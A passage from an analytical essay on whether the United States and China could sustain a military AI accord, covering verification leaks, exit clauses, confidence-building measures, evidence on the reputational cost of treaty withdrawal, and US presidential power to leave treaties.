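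Daley's remedies are meant only to slow this cycle. Monitoring equipment should reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and the inspected country should be able to check what information has left the site. Scientists from both sides should test the methods before negotiations begin, so that opponents find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement is near.

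Such testing has a precedent, though not an entirely encouraging one. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The system has since detected North Korea's underground explosions. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

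Nobody has yet run an AI monitoring system between rival powers, so Daley's cycle is a prediction. The INF negotiators showed that a good technical idea can make inspections more acceptable, but they were counting missiles and did not have to worry that future software would find new secrets in old records. Daley also assumes that both governments want to avoid surprise. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

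### Why verification does not prevent an open exit

The United States announced its withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, so detecting them required no inspections. Inspectors in Iran checked only Iran's compliance with the nuclear agreement, not whether the United States would keep its own commitments.

Coe and Vaynman's model distinguishes between B arming in secret while inspectors are still there and B shutting them out before arming. Monitoring deters secret arming by making it likely that A will notice. If B shuts the inspectors out, A knows immediately, and only the prospect of A's response can deter B.

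Monitoring can also make openly leaving an agreement more attractive. Neither side can take back what it has revealed during inspections. If A has learned enough from them to gain a military advantage, B may want to leave and end the inspections before A acts on what it knows. A may also prefer to leave so that it can exploit the information.

Early detection helped A in the worked example because it gave A time to respond. If the other side withdraws openly, A has only the accord's notice period, which may be too short if A has given up something that takes years to rebuild. If Chinese officials mainly fear that the next American president will withdraw, sensors in American data centres will do little to reassure them.

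### Design features that could make an agreement last

Negotiators can still make an exit less likely or less harmful. Suppose state A must give up something worth 10 when an accord begins and then gains 2 a year from it, so that A breaks even after five years. If state B has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, the accord will last five years on average and A can expect no net gain. If the chance is 10 per cent, it will last ten years on average and A can expect a net gain of 10.

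The oldest safeguard is a notice period. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which was useful because battleships took longer than that to build. The same notice might be less useful in an AI accord, because a government could lawfully develop new software during the notice period and start using it on the day the accord ended.

Short terms with the option to renew suit a technology that changes quickly. A government that could not promise to keep a rule for fifteen years might promise to keep it for three, and if its interests changed, it could let the accord expire instead of revoking it. But few governments will give up much for three years of restraint, and each renewal is a chance to make new demands. A treaty can also make renewal too hard, as New START did by allowing only one extension. Automatic renewal reduces this problem because the agreement continues unless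 a party acts to end it.

If the two sides make their concessions step by step, neither has to risk much at once. In the example, A could give up 2 in each of five years instead of 10 at the start, and continue only while B was doing its part. If B left after two years, A would have given up 4. The benefits would probably also be smaller at first, and any quarrel could stop the process before it was finished.

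The Iran agreement shows what can happen when one side goes first. By January 2016 Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and it received the main sanctions relief only after that. The United States could restore its sanctions with a signature, but Iran could not quickly undo what it had done. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the United States left the agreement, then began to exceed them in stages.

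Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also favour proceeding in stages, although their aim is much more ambitious. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban the training of AI models above a certain scale and to monitor training at a somewhat smaller scale. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other, and acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

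The parties can also agree in advance how to respond to a breach. Under Daley's imagined accord, they would define a serious breach and set consequences for it, such as closer inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. This might help a government that has proof of cheating but would otherwise hesitate to act on it.

The Iran agreement had a penalty for serious Iranian violations but no comparable one for an American exit. If Iran seriously broke its promises, a procedure could restore United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed their right to do so. A penalty for leaving would be most credible if the other side controlled it, for example by restricting access to its own market. But heavy penalties would also discourage governments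 from joining, which is the trade-off that Helfer described for exit clauses.

None of these features can keep a great power in an agreement it is determined to leave. They can reduce what its partner would lose if it left, so the partner needs less trust to sign.

### Confidence-building measures

Governments can also avoid much of the verification problem by promising less. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think such steps may suit military AI better than formal limits for now, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) similarly recommend an official US-China dialogue on military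 AI that builds on the two countries' 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 in this category because these measures include neither verification nor enforcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

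The best example of a lasting measure is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past an American aircraft carrier. Either navy might have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

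The agreement barred commanders from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships as if to attack, and from shining searchlights at the bridge. Commanders had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and stay far enough away to avoid a collision. The two governments also promised to warn mariners of dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days ahead, and their officers met every year to review complaints.

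The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before their leaders signed the ABM Treaty. The agreement outlasted both that treaty and the Soviet Union. Officers from the two navies kept meeting through most of the hostility of the 1980s. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters that the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea, but neither government ended the agreement.

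The design of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement probably helped it last. It renewed automatically every three years, and a government that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice. Naval officers handled most disputes privately, apart from the larger quarrels between their governments. The agreement also needed no inspectors, because crews could see for themselves when the other side broke the rules.

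The agreement also required very little of the two navies. Neither gave up a ship or a weapon, so leaving would have gained them almost nothing, and each had its own reasons to avoid collisions. The agreement's long survival is therefore good evidence that rivals can keep a modest promise when relations are bad, but it does little to show that better design could have saved the ABM Treaty.

A similar agreement could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near the other side's forces. Crews could see if a drone came too close or ignored a signal, and film it as evidence. But they could not tell whether a person or a program was steering it, so the agreement could not regulate whether a human was in control.

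## Whether governments that withdraw lose later agreements

A government that leaves an agreement may find other governments less willing to sign new ones with it. The reputational view predicts that every state that hears of the exit will become more cautious, while Schmidt's theory predicts this only for the treaty's remaining members. If governments instead follow only their present interests, cooperation should decline as those interests diverge, and the exit itself should have no further effect.

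### Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders

Schmidt tested these predictions with the United Nations' public register of treaties, which recorded 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties and 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010. Some withdrawals were amicable, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved their alliance together in 1991. Schmidt excluded these, leaving 572 cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Because one exit often prompts more, Schmidt then kept only the first exit from each treaty, a total of 222 cases.

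For each case, Schmidt counted the treaties that other states ratified each year and the withdrawing state had already joined. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Schmidt scored Canada's cooperation with the United States that year as four. A fall in this number reflects choices by the other states, since the withdrawing state had already joined the treaties.

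The number might also fall for reasons unrelated to the exit, such as a shortage of new treaties. Schmidt therefore matched each remaining member of the abandoned treaty with up to five non-members that were similar in trade, power and level of democracy, and that had cooperated with the leaver to a similar degree over the previous four years. In an invented example, State C leaves a treaty that it shared with two other states, while four states outside that treaty also deal with C.

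| Average number of treaties joined with C | Before the exit | After the exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the abandoned treaty | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both groups joined fewer treaties with C, but the members' average fell by 0.5 more. Schmidt attributes only this additional fall to C's exit. The method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if C had stayed.

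In the real data, treaty members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state, relative to non-members, over the seven years after an exit. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and peaked at 9.8 per cent after four. An average treaty had about 25 members, which together would have made some 368 ratifications in those seven years had no state left. The estimate implies that they made 29 fewer.

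Non-members ratified about as many treaties with the leaver as before, although they had room to cut back. This result supports Schmidt's theory over the idea that leaving a treaty damages a government's reputation everywhere. Schmidt also repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no decline in cooperation among members before the real exit. If diverging interests alone explained the decline, it should have started by then. But interests can change suddenly, for instance when a new government takes office, so this test does not completely rule out that explanation. If a change in the leavers' own policy explained the result, one might expect them to have singled out their former partners, but they did not.

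Withdrawal has a modest effect on later agreements, since a government that leaves a treaty still gets more than nine-tenths of the ratifications it could otherwise have expected from the remaining members.

### Subject and prominence

Schmidt compared exits from security and economic treaties, where the material harm is most direct, with exits from human rights and environmental treaties. In both groups, members cut back on agreements of the same kind after an exit. After exits from security and economic treaties, they also cut back on human rights and environmental agreements. They cut back much less on security and economic agreements after exits from human rights and environmental treaties, and some of that decline may have begun before the exit.

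This is evidence against Downs and Jones's argument that a state has separate reputations for separate subjects, at least among the members of a treaty it has left. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so the combined result mostly reflects economic treaties.

Members reacted more strongly when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it was the founding charter of an international organisation. The effect was not statistically significant for treaties with fewer than 19 members. It was strongest after the Cold War.

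Great powers may be a partial exception to the main finding. Schmidt's appendix reports that after major powers left treaties, the average number of treaties that non-members joined with them also dipped slightly. Schmidt mentions this only to show that non-members could cut back, but it is also roughly what the reputational view would predict for the exits that attract the most attention.

### France and NATO in 1966

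Because there were so few withdrawals from security treaties to analyse, Schmidt examined one in detail. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave a NATO treaty on the status of allied forces, although France remained in the alliance. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated the cost of leaving France at between $175 million and $275 million.

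The exit surprised nobody, since de Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and the allies had been preparing since the summer of 1965. On Guzman's account, observers learn little from events they already expect. The allies were still angry. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked de Gaulle whether the demand that American troops leave included the dead in military cemeteries. In April, senior American officials decided to press West Germany to offer terms France would not accept for keeping its troops on German soil.

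From 1966, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France, relative to other states, but cooperation with France had recovered by 1972. In most of Schmidt's cases, cooperation was still below its earlier level ten years after the exit. France's isolation made some agreements easier for other states to reach. The United States, the Soviet Union and others concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without France, which joined only in 1992.

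Outsiders reacted differently. Schmidt found no statement by a Japanese official in two months of coverage in The Japan Times, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt takes the Soviet offer as a sign that the Soviet Union did not doubt French reliability. But the offer is weak evidence of trust, because Moscow stood to gain from a split in NATO whether or not it trusted France.

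### What the treaty data leave out

Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties because the register often does not show which side ended the treaty, and either party could be responsible for a later drop in cooperation. This exclusion leaves out the main American-Russian nuclear treaties. The data also end in 2010, before the United States left the Iran agreement and Open Skies.

The register also mostly records exits that followed the rules. Only two of the 222 broke the treaty's notice period. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none of the required six months' notice when it left the International Rice Commission. Governments that simply stop complying do not appear in the register. Schmidt thinks the true effect is larger than the estimate, because the data omit the most flagrant cases and include many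 trivial ones.

Schmidt's count of ratifications, like Helfer's count of exits, gives every treaty the same weight. Few governments decide whether to join a treaty with a hundred members based on their opinion of one of them, but two rivals negotiating an accord think mainly about each other. An earlier withdrawal could reduce the chance of a bilateral agreement by much more than 8 per cent, or the two sides' interests could outweigh the damage completely.

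Research on international organisations suggests that non-members also penalise governments that leave. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that after a government leaves an organisation, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it or elect it to the United Nations Security Council, and analysts rate it a greater political risk. Many of the investors and governments making these judgements do not belong to the organisation, so the results support the reputational view better than Schmidt's do. Some of these penalties hardly apply to great powers, however. The United States and China, for example, do not need to be elected to the Security Council because they have permanent seats.

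Governments can also gain by threatening to leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) describe withdrawal as a last attempt to bargain for changes. They say that about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw are not carried out. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

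About half of the governments that leave an organisation later return to it. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. A partner could take some comfort from these returns, but less than if they had lasted.

### What this implies for China

Schmidt did not study how China reacted to American exits, so any conclusion about China is an inference. Of the six lost agreements, China had joined only the Iran agreement. If Schmidt's theory holds for China, the American repudiation of that agreement should have made Chinese officials less willing to sign agreements with the United States, while the American exits from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties should have had little or no effect on their willingness.

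Both parts of this inference can be doubted. The Iran agreement was a political commitment among a handful of governments, and Schmidt found no significant effect for treaties with so few members. But a major power left it publicly, which should have made the reaction stronger. Schmidt's data cannot show which influence was greater.

The ABM Treaty is a difficult case for the second part. China had never signed it, but Chinese strategists had a material reason to resent the US withdrawal because they feared American missile defences.

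China has also had more direct experience of American exits recently. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention, of which China is a member. This would make the United States the only country outside the convention, according to *The US Will Stand Alone Outside the World's Climate Treaty* (2026) by SEEC, a group of Democrats in Congress. On Schmidt's theory, this exit should matter more to China than the one from Open Skies, but in the data, exits from environmental treaties had only a muted effect on security and economic cooperation.

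### Experiments on broken promises

Survey experiments directly study what people believe about a state that has withdrawn from an agreement, which counts of ratifications do not show. They give people versions of the same story that differ in one fact and compare the answers.

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promised peaceful relations in return. Some respondents read that China had kept a deal with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The scenarios also differed in whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

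Respondents rated how likely China was to leave American forces in the region alone if the United States gave in to its demand. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.72 when China had broken its deal with Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept the deal. Chinese military superiority lowered the rating by about 0.2. Respondents were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand when China had kept the deal. These results support the reputational view, because respondents judged China's promise to the United States by how it had treated a third country. But even when China had a good record, the average rating was only about the middle of the scale.

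In this design, China also behaved more aggressively when it went back on the deal with Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken deal. A survey experiment in May 2024 avoided this problem. Its 1,515 American respondents all read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that this could be considered a breach of China's earlier promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's of military restraint. The build-up was the same for both groups, so any difference in their answers came from the broken promise.

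Respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a four-point scale. Being told about the broken promise lowered the average rating by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan. The share who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points, while the 5-point fall for Japan was not statistically significant. This fits Mercer's theory if Americans disliked the Chinese build-up but welcomed the Japanese one. If Chinese citizens judge the United States in the same way, an American withdrawal would damage its credibility more in Beijing than in London or Tokyo.

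The same respondents trusted both governments less, but their willingness to cooperate with either on matters of shared concern hardly changed. This may help reconcile the reputational view with Schmidt's finding about outsiders. A state that learns of a broken promise may trust the government that broke it less but keep signing agreements with it, because the agreements are still useful or because the state has found other ways to protect itself.

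Neither of these surveys included Chinese respondents. For *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020. Respondents considered a new trade agreement with another country. Some read that the country had kept its earlier trade promises, some that it had broken them, and some read nothing about its record. The country was an ally, an adversary, unnamed, or the other power (China for US respondents, the United States for Chinese respondents). In every version, it pledged to honour the new agreement.

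Among Americans, a record of broken promises lowered support for the agreement by about 30 per cent compared with no information, while a record of kept promises raised it by much less. Chinese respondents reacted in the same direction, but the difference between the two effects was smaller. This stronger reaction to broken promises resembles the worked example in which government A lost trust in B faster than it regained it. With no information about the partner's record, Americans were clearly more willing to sign with an ally than with China, but when the partner had broken promises, their answers for allies, adversaries and China no longer differed significantly.

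In a second experiment, respondents chose between two trade agreements whose partners had different records on several subjects. Americans chose a partner that had kept its military promises about 55 per cent of the time and one that had broken them about 45 per cent of the time, and the Chinese figures were almost the same. Broken trade promises made a bigger difference, especially in China, where respondents chose a partner that had kept them 63 per cent of the time and one that had broken them 38 per cent of the time. A partner's military record therefore affected support for a trade agreement, as Schelling would expect, but respondents gave the most weight to its trade record, which is closer to what Downs and Jones argue. Schweinberger did not test whether broken trade promises would reduce support for an arms control agreement.

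### How far public answers stand for governments

Officials, not ordinary citizens, negotiate treaties, and Cebul and colleagues accept that officials tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. They still expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, even if the size of the effect differs, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

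Officials already know the other country's record, which is probably a bigger difference between real negotiations and the experiments. An experiment measures how people react when they learn of a broken promise and have little other information. A Chinese diplomat has known about the American exits for years, and weighs them alongside intelligence reports and the terms on offer. The experiments show that people can draw the inference the reputational view describes, but give little idea of how much it would affect a real negotiation.

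Public opinion can also affect governments directly. An American president may need support in Congress for an accord with China. Schweinberger argues that Chinese opinion matters too, because the Communist Party depends on public acceptance even without elections. But the party controls the press and can influence which broken promises people hear about. Public distrust of the United States may therefore matter less when Chinese leaders want a deal than when they want a reason to refuse one.

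### What happened after the ABM withdrawal

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the best-documented exit between two great powers, does not fully fit any of the theories. Ivanov, who was Russia's foreign minister at the time, writes in *After Ditching the INF Treaty, the U.S. Risks Further Isolation* (2018) that Putin met Bush several times to propose ways of saving the treaty. Ivanov adds that the withdrawal damaged confidence between the two governments and became "a serious obstacle" to their cooperation on other nuclear matters.

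Yet Ivanov was still foreign minister when the two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, five months after the American notice. The treaty committed each country to have no more than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had been content to make reductions without a treaty, but Putin wanted a legally binding one. Russia's request is hard to explain if the American withdrawal had destroyed its belief in American promises. The interests view explains it easily, since Russia could not afford to match the American arsenal and wanted a limit on it.

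New START followed in 2010, with far more verification than the Moscow Treaty. By then the dispute over missile defence had affected what Russia was willing to promise. The treaty's preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia declared at the signing that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. In 2018 Ivanov, going by the record of earlier exits, expected the United States to decide quickly against extending New START, but it extended the treaty in 2021, after Trump had left office.

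Russia went on citing the ABM withdrawal for years. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat, a manoeuvring glider called Avangard and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as a response to the American exit and the defences that followed it. He may have overstated the connection, since Sarmat was due to replace an ageing Soviet missile and Avangard grew out of research begun in the 1980s. The American defences also remained small. By 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. Ivanov himself argued that the United States had in effect been forced to comply with the treaty it had left, because it lacked the technology and money for a full system. But Russian planners had to consider what the United States might build later, now that no treaty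 prevented it.

The clearest loss was START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993. It would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which are especially dangerous in a crisis because each is both a powerful weapon and a tempting target. Russia's parliament had made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from that treaty took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. Neither the Moscow Treaty nor New START restored the ban, which would have prohibited Russia's Sarmat missile.

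## Whether distrust attaches to a leader or to a country

If other governments blame a treaty withdrawal on the leader who ordered it, their distrust should fade when that leader leaves office. If they blame the country, the distrust could last through several changes of government, and even a president who wanted an agreement would inherit it. The Russian record fits both readings. Putin was still citing the ABM withdrawal in 2018, nine years after Bush, who had ordered it, left office. Russia signed New START with Obama fifteen months after Bush left, which might suggest that the change of president helped, but it had also signed the Moscow Treaty with Bush.

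### Punishing the leader and forgiving the successor

*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) argues for directing distrust at leaders rather than countries. During the Kosovo war of 1999, President Bill Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia, only with their leaders. McGillivray and Smith ask what would happen if governments acted on such statements, refusing to cooperate with a leader who had broken an agreement but resuming cooperation as soon as the country replaced that leader.

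Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating a partner that cooperates, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In Kydd's model, by contrast, a benign government has no wish to cheat. In their example, a government gets T = 4 for exploiting its partner, R = 3 when both cooperate and P = 2 when both cheat. Let d be the value of a payoff in the next round as a share of the same payoff now. A patient government has a d close to 1.

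Suppose first that governments punish countries and never again cooperate with one that has cheated. A government that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, while one that cheats gets T once and P from then on. Keeping it is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is 1/2 with these payoffs.

If governments punish only leaders, the citizens of a country that has cheated can restore cooperation by replacing their leader, at a cost K. They gain R − P in every later round, so it pays them to do this when

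K ≤ (R − P)d / (1 − d).

A leader with such citizens loses office by cheating. If holding office is worth V a round, the leader keeps the agreement when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + V).

With V at 10, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11, so even a leader who cared little about the country's future gains would keep the agreement to stay in power. But the citizens must also be willing to remove the leader. At d = 1/11 they would do so only if K were 0.1 or less, so removal would have to require almost no sacrifice from them.

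The lower threshold applies only if both countries can remove their leaders easily. Otherwise the threshold returns to 1/2, and relations with a leader who has cheated may stay bad until that leader dies or loses power. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, whose Arab neighbours in the Gulf cut economic ties because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered help to his son, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

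Chinese citizens cannot vote their leader out, so the United States and China would not benefit from the lower threshold. They could still make a fresh start after a change of leader.

The model also fits American politics imperfectly. In the model, voters dismiss a leader over a broken agreement, even if they liked the breach, because they want cooperation back. But Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* (2026) reports that after Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, support for it among the Republicans surveyed was 9.3 percentage points lower than before. Many of the president's supporters seem to have adopted his view. A second-term president also has no future term to lose.

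McGillivray and Smith assume for convenience that a leader who has lost office never returns. But Trump lost the 2020 election and became president again in January 2025, so a government that had blamed him and forgiven the United States in 2021 had to deal with him again.

### Why a new president may not be enough

A partner can forgive a new president for a predecessor's exit and still expect a later president to leave. If each new president had a one-in-four chance of leaving an accord, the accord would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving one change of president, 56 per cent of surviving two and 42 per cent of surviving three. A partner that must make a lasting concession would care about these odds even if it fully trusted the president who signed.

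The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined under President Joe Biden in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) reports that participants in a July 2026 meeting of lawyers, scholars and congressional staff argued that when each administration undoes its predecessor's commitments, the United States finds it harder to make credible new ones.

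A partner might also distrust a particular political party. Republican presidents ordered all four American exits in the table of lost agreements. But either party is likely to hold the presidency at some point during a fifteen-year agreement, so over that period distrusting one party is not very different from distrusting the country.

### Who can end an American commitment

These odds would improve if Congress or the courts could stop a president from withdrawing from an agreement. The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it ends them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that the president's freedom to withdraw depends partly on the form of the agreement.

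| Form of commitment | How the United States enters it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president ratifies it after two-thirds of the senators present consent | In practice the president; no court has decided whether Congress can prevent it |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president concludes it with the backing of an ordinary law | Disputed, though the Justice Department has claimed broad power for the president |
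| Sole executive agreement | The president concludes it alone | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president makes it alone | The president alone |

A treaty is therefore much harder to enter than to leave. In the nineteenth century, though, presidents and Congress usually shared the decision to leave one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). President William McKinley was the first to act alone, ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899, and acting alone became the normal practice during the twentieth century.

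The Supreme Court has considered the question only once, in *Goldwater v. Carter*, the 1979 case over the defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued, and a trial court agreed with them that President Carter could not end the treaty alone, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, voted for dismissal because Congress had taken no formal action against the president. If it had, Powell wrote, the court would have had a duty to decide.

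Presidents have ended dozens of treaties on their own since then, according to *Treaty Exit in the United States*. The legal scholar Harold Koh argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that such an "inapposite and outmoded" case cannot support a general power to leave. A foreign government has little reason to wait for this debate to be settled, because no court has ever brought the United States back into a treaty that a president had left.

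### The notice that Congress required for Open Skies

In December 2019 Congress passed a law on the Open Skies Treaty that required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four congressional committees at least 120 days before the United States told the other parties that it was leaving. The secretaries had to certify that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted those parties. An earlier version in the House of Representatives would have cut off Defense Department money for a withdrawal unless the secretaries met certain conditions.

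The two secretaries wrote to Congress on 22 May 2020 with both certifications, but said the president had ordered the notice sent at once. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that only the president can carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy, that this includes using a treaty's exit clause, and that Congress therefore could not make the president wait. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive had publicly claimed exclusive power to leave treaties.

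The chairmen of two House committees called the withdrawal a "direct violation" of the law, according to the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action afterwards.

If the Trump administration had waited the 120 days required by law, Biden could probably have cancelled the withdrawal. The treaty required six months' notice, so the United States left on 22 November 2020, while Trump was still in office. With the wait, the administration could not have given notice until 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021, two months into Biden's presidency. Biden opposed the withdrawal, as the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) noted, and the Vienna Convention lets a government revoke a notice before it takes effect. Once the United States was out, however, Biden's administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russian violations,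 which shows that a successor who disagrees with an exit may still leave it in place.

In 2023 Congress tried again with a stronger law, which forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement, without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first American law to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two lead sponsors. In 2026, as Trump's secretary of state, Rubio said that the United States would have to re-examine its relations with NATO after the war with Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Can Trump pull US out of NATO* (2026).

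Congress could write a similar law for a military AI accord. Powell's reasoning suggests that a court would be more willing to hear a case if a president broke such a law, but someone would still have to show that the exit had injured them personally, and members of Congress have often failed to do so. Several participants in the Brookings discussion also doubted that the executive would respect the NATO law's notice period after what happened over Open Skies. The Justice Department has not withdrawn its 2020 opinion. Such a law might make an exit slower and more embarrassing, which has some value to a partner, but it would not guarantee that the United States stayed in the accord.

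### Iran's demand for a guarantee

Iran, which asked for a guarantee in 2021, is the clearest test of whether a country trusts a new president after a predecessor has left an agreement. Obama had treated the nuclear agreement as a political commitment. If that was right, no law prevented a president from leaving it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) pointed out fifteen months before Trump did so. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had also warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

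Biden had opposed the withdrawal and wanted to return to the agreement. On McGillivray and Smith's account, Iran should have been ready to resume cooperation. It did negotiate, mostly through intermediaries in Vienna, but it demanded an assurance that no later president would leave again. The American negotiators replied that no president could bind a successor. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, which Biden had no prospect of getting, and a later president could have withdrawn from it too.

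Iran then looked for protection that did not depend on an American promise. It reportedly wanted to store its advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, instead of destroying them, so that it could restart them quickly if the United States left the agreement. It also wanted foreign companies to have time to wind up their business in Iran before sanctions returned. These terms resemble the design features that reduce what a partner loses if the other side leaves, and they made the agreement less attractive to the United States because Iran would have given up less.

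The talks stalled in September 2022. Distrust of American promises was one reason, but the two sides also disagreed over American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards and over an international investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Biden had kept most of Trump's sanctions in force during the talks, so Iran had seen little practical change under the new president.

Iran's concern about the next president proved reasonable. Trump returned to office in January 2025, restored his policy of "maximum pressure" and then opened negotiations on a new agreement. On 13 June, two days before another planned round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. American and Israeli air strikes began a larger war on 28 February 2026.

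The 2018 withdrawal was only one cause of this sequence. When the United States left, Iran was still keeping to the agreement's 3.67 per cent limit on uranium enrichment. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran would probably not have had this stockpile if the agreement had survived, and the stockpile was a large part of the case for attacking. But Iran chose to enrich that far when it could have responded to the sanctions in other ways. Israel had opposed the agreement from the start and might have attacked anyway. Its fighting with Iran and Iran's allies after October 2023 had also weakened Iranian air defences, which made an attack easier.

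The strikes make it harder to measure how much distrust the 2018 withdrawal caused. An Iranian official who refuses an American offer today may be thinking more of the bombs that fell between rounds of talks than of the withdrawal. The talks with Biden are better evidence because they took place before the strikes and under a different president. They suggest that Iran distinguished between Biden and Trump but did not expect the difference to protect it for long.

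Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiating team for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, warned in 2018 that the American withdrawal would give other countries "less reason to trust Washington on future deals". Chinese officials took part in the Vienna talks, where American negotiators said that no president could make the promise Iran wanted.

### How American divisions look to an ally

Iran had been hostile to the United States for four decades, so its reaction may be a poor guide to how other countries would react. For *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed about 2,000 adults in Britain, one of America's closest allies, in October 2018. Some first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, others read that Americans increasingly disliked members of the other party, and a control group read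 neither.

The reminders had no significant effect on whether respondents thought the United States would defend Britain or keep its existing commitments. But reading about policy disagreements made them less willing to see Britain join future agreements with the United States, and about 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner in future. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of these answers.

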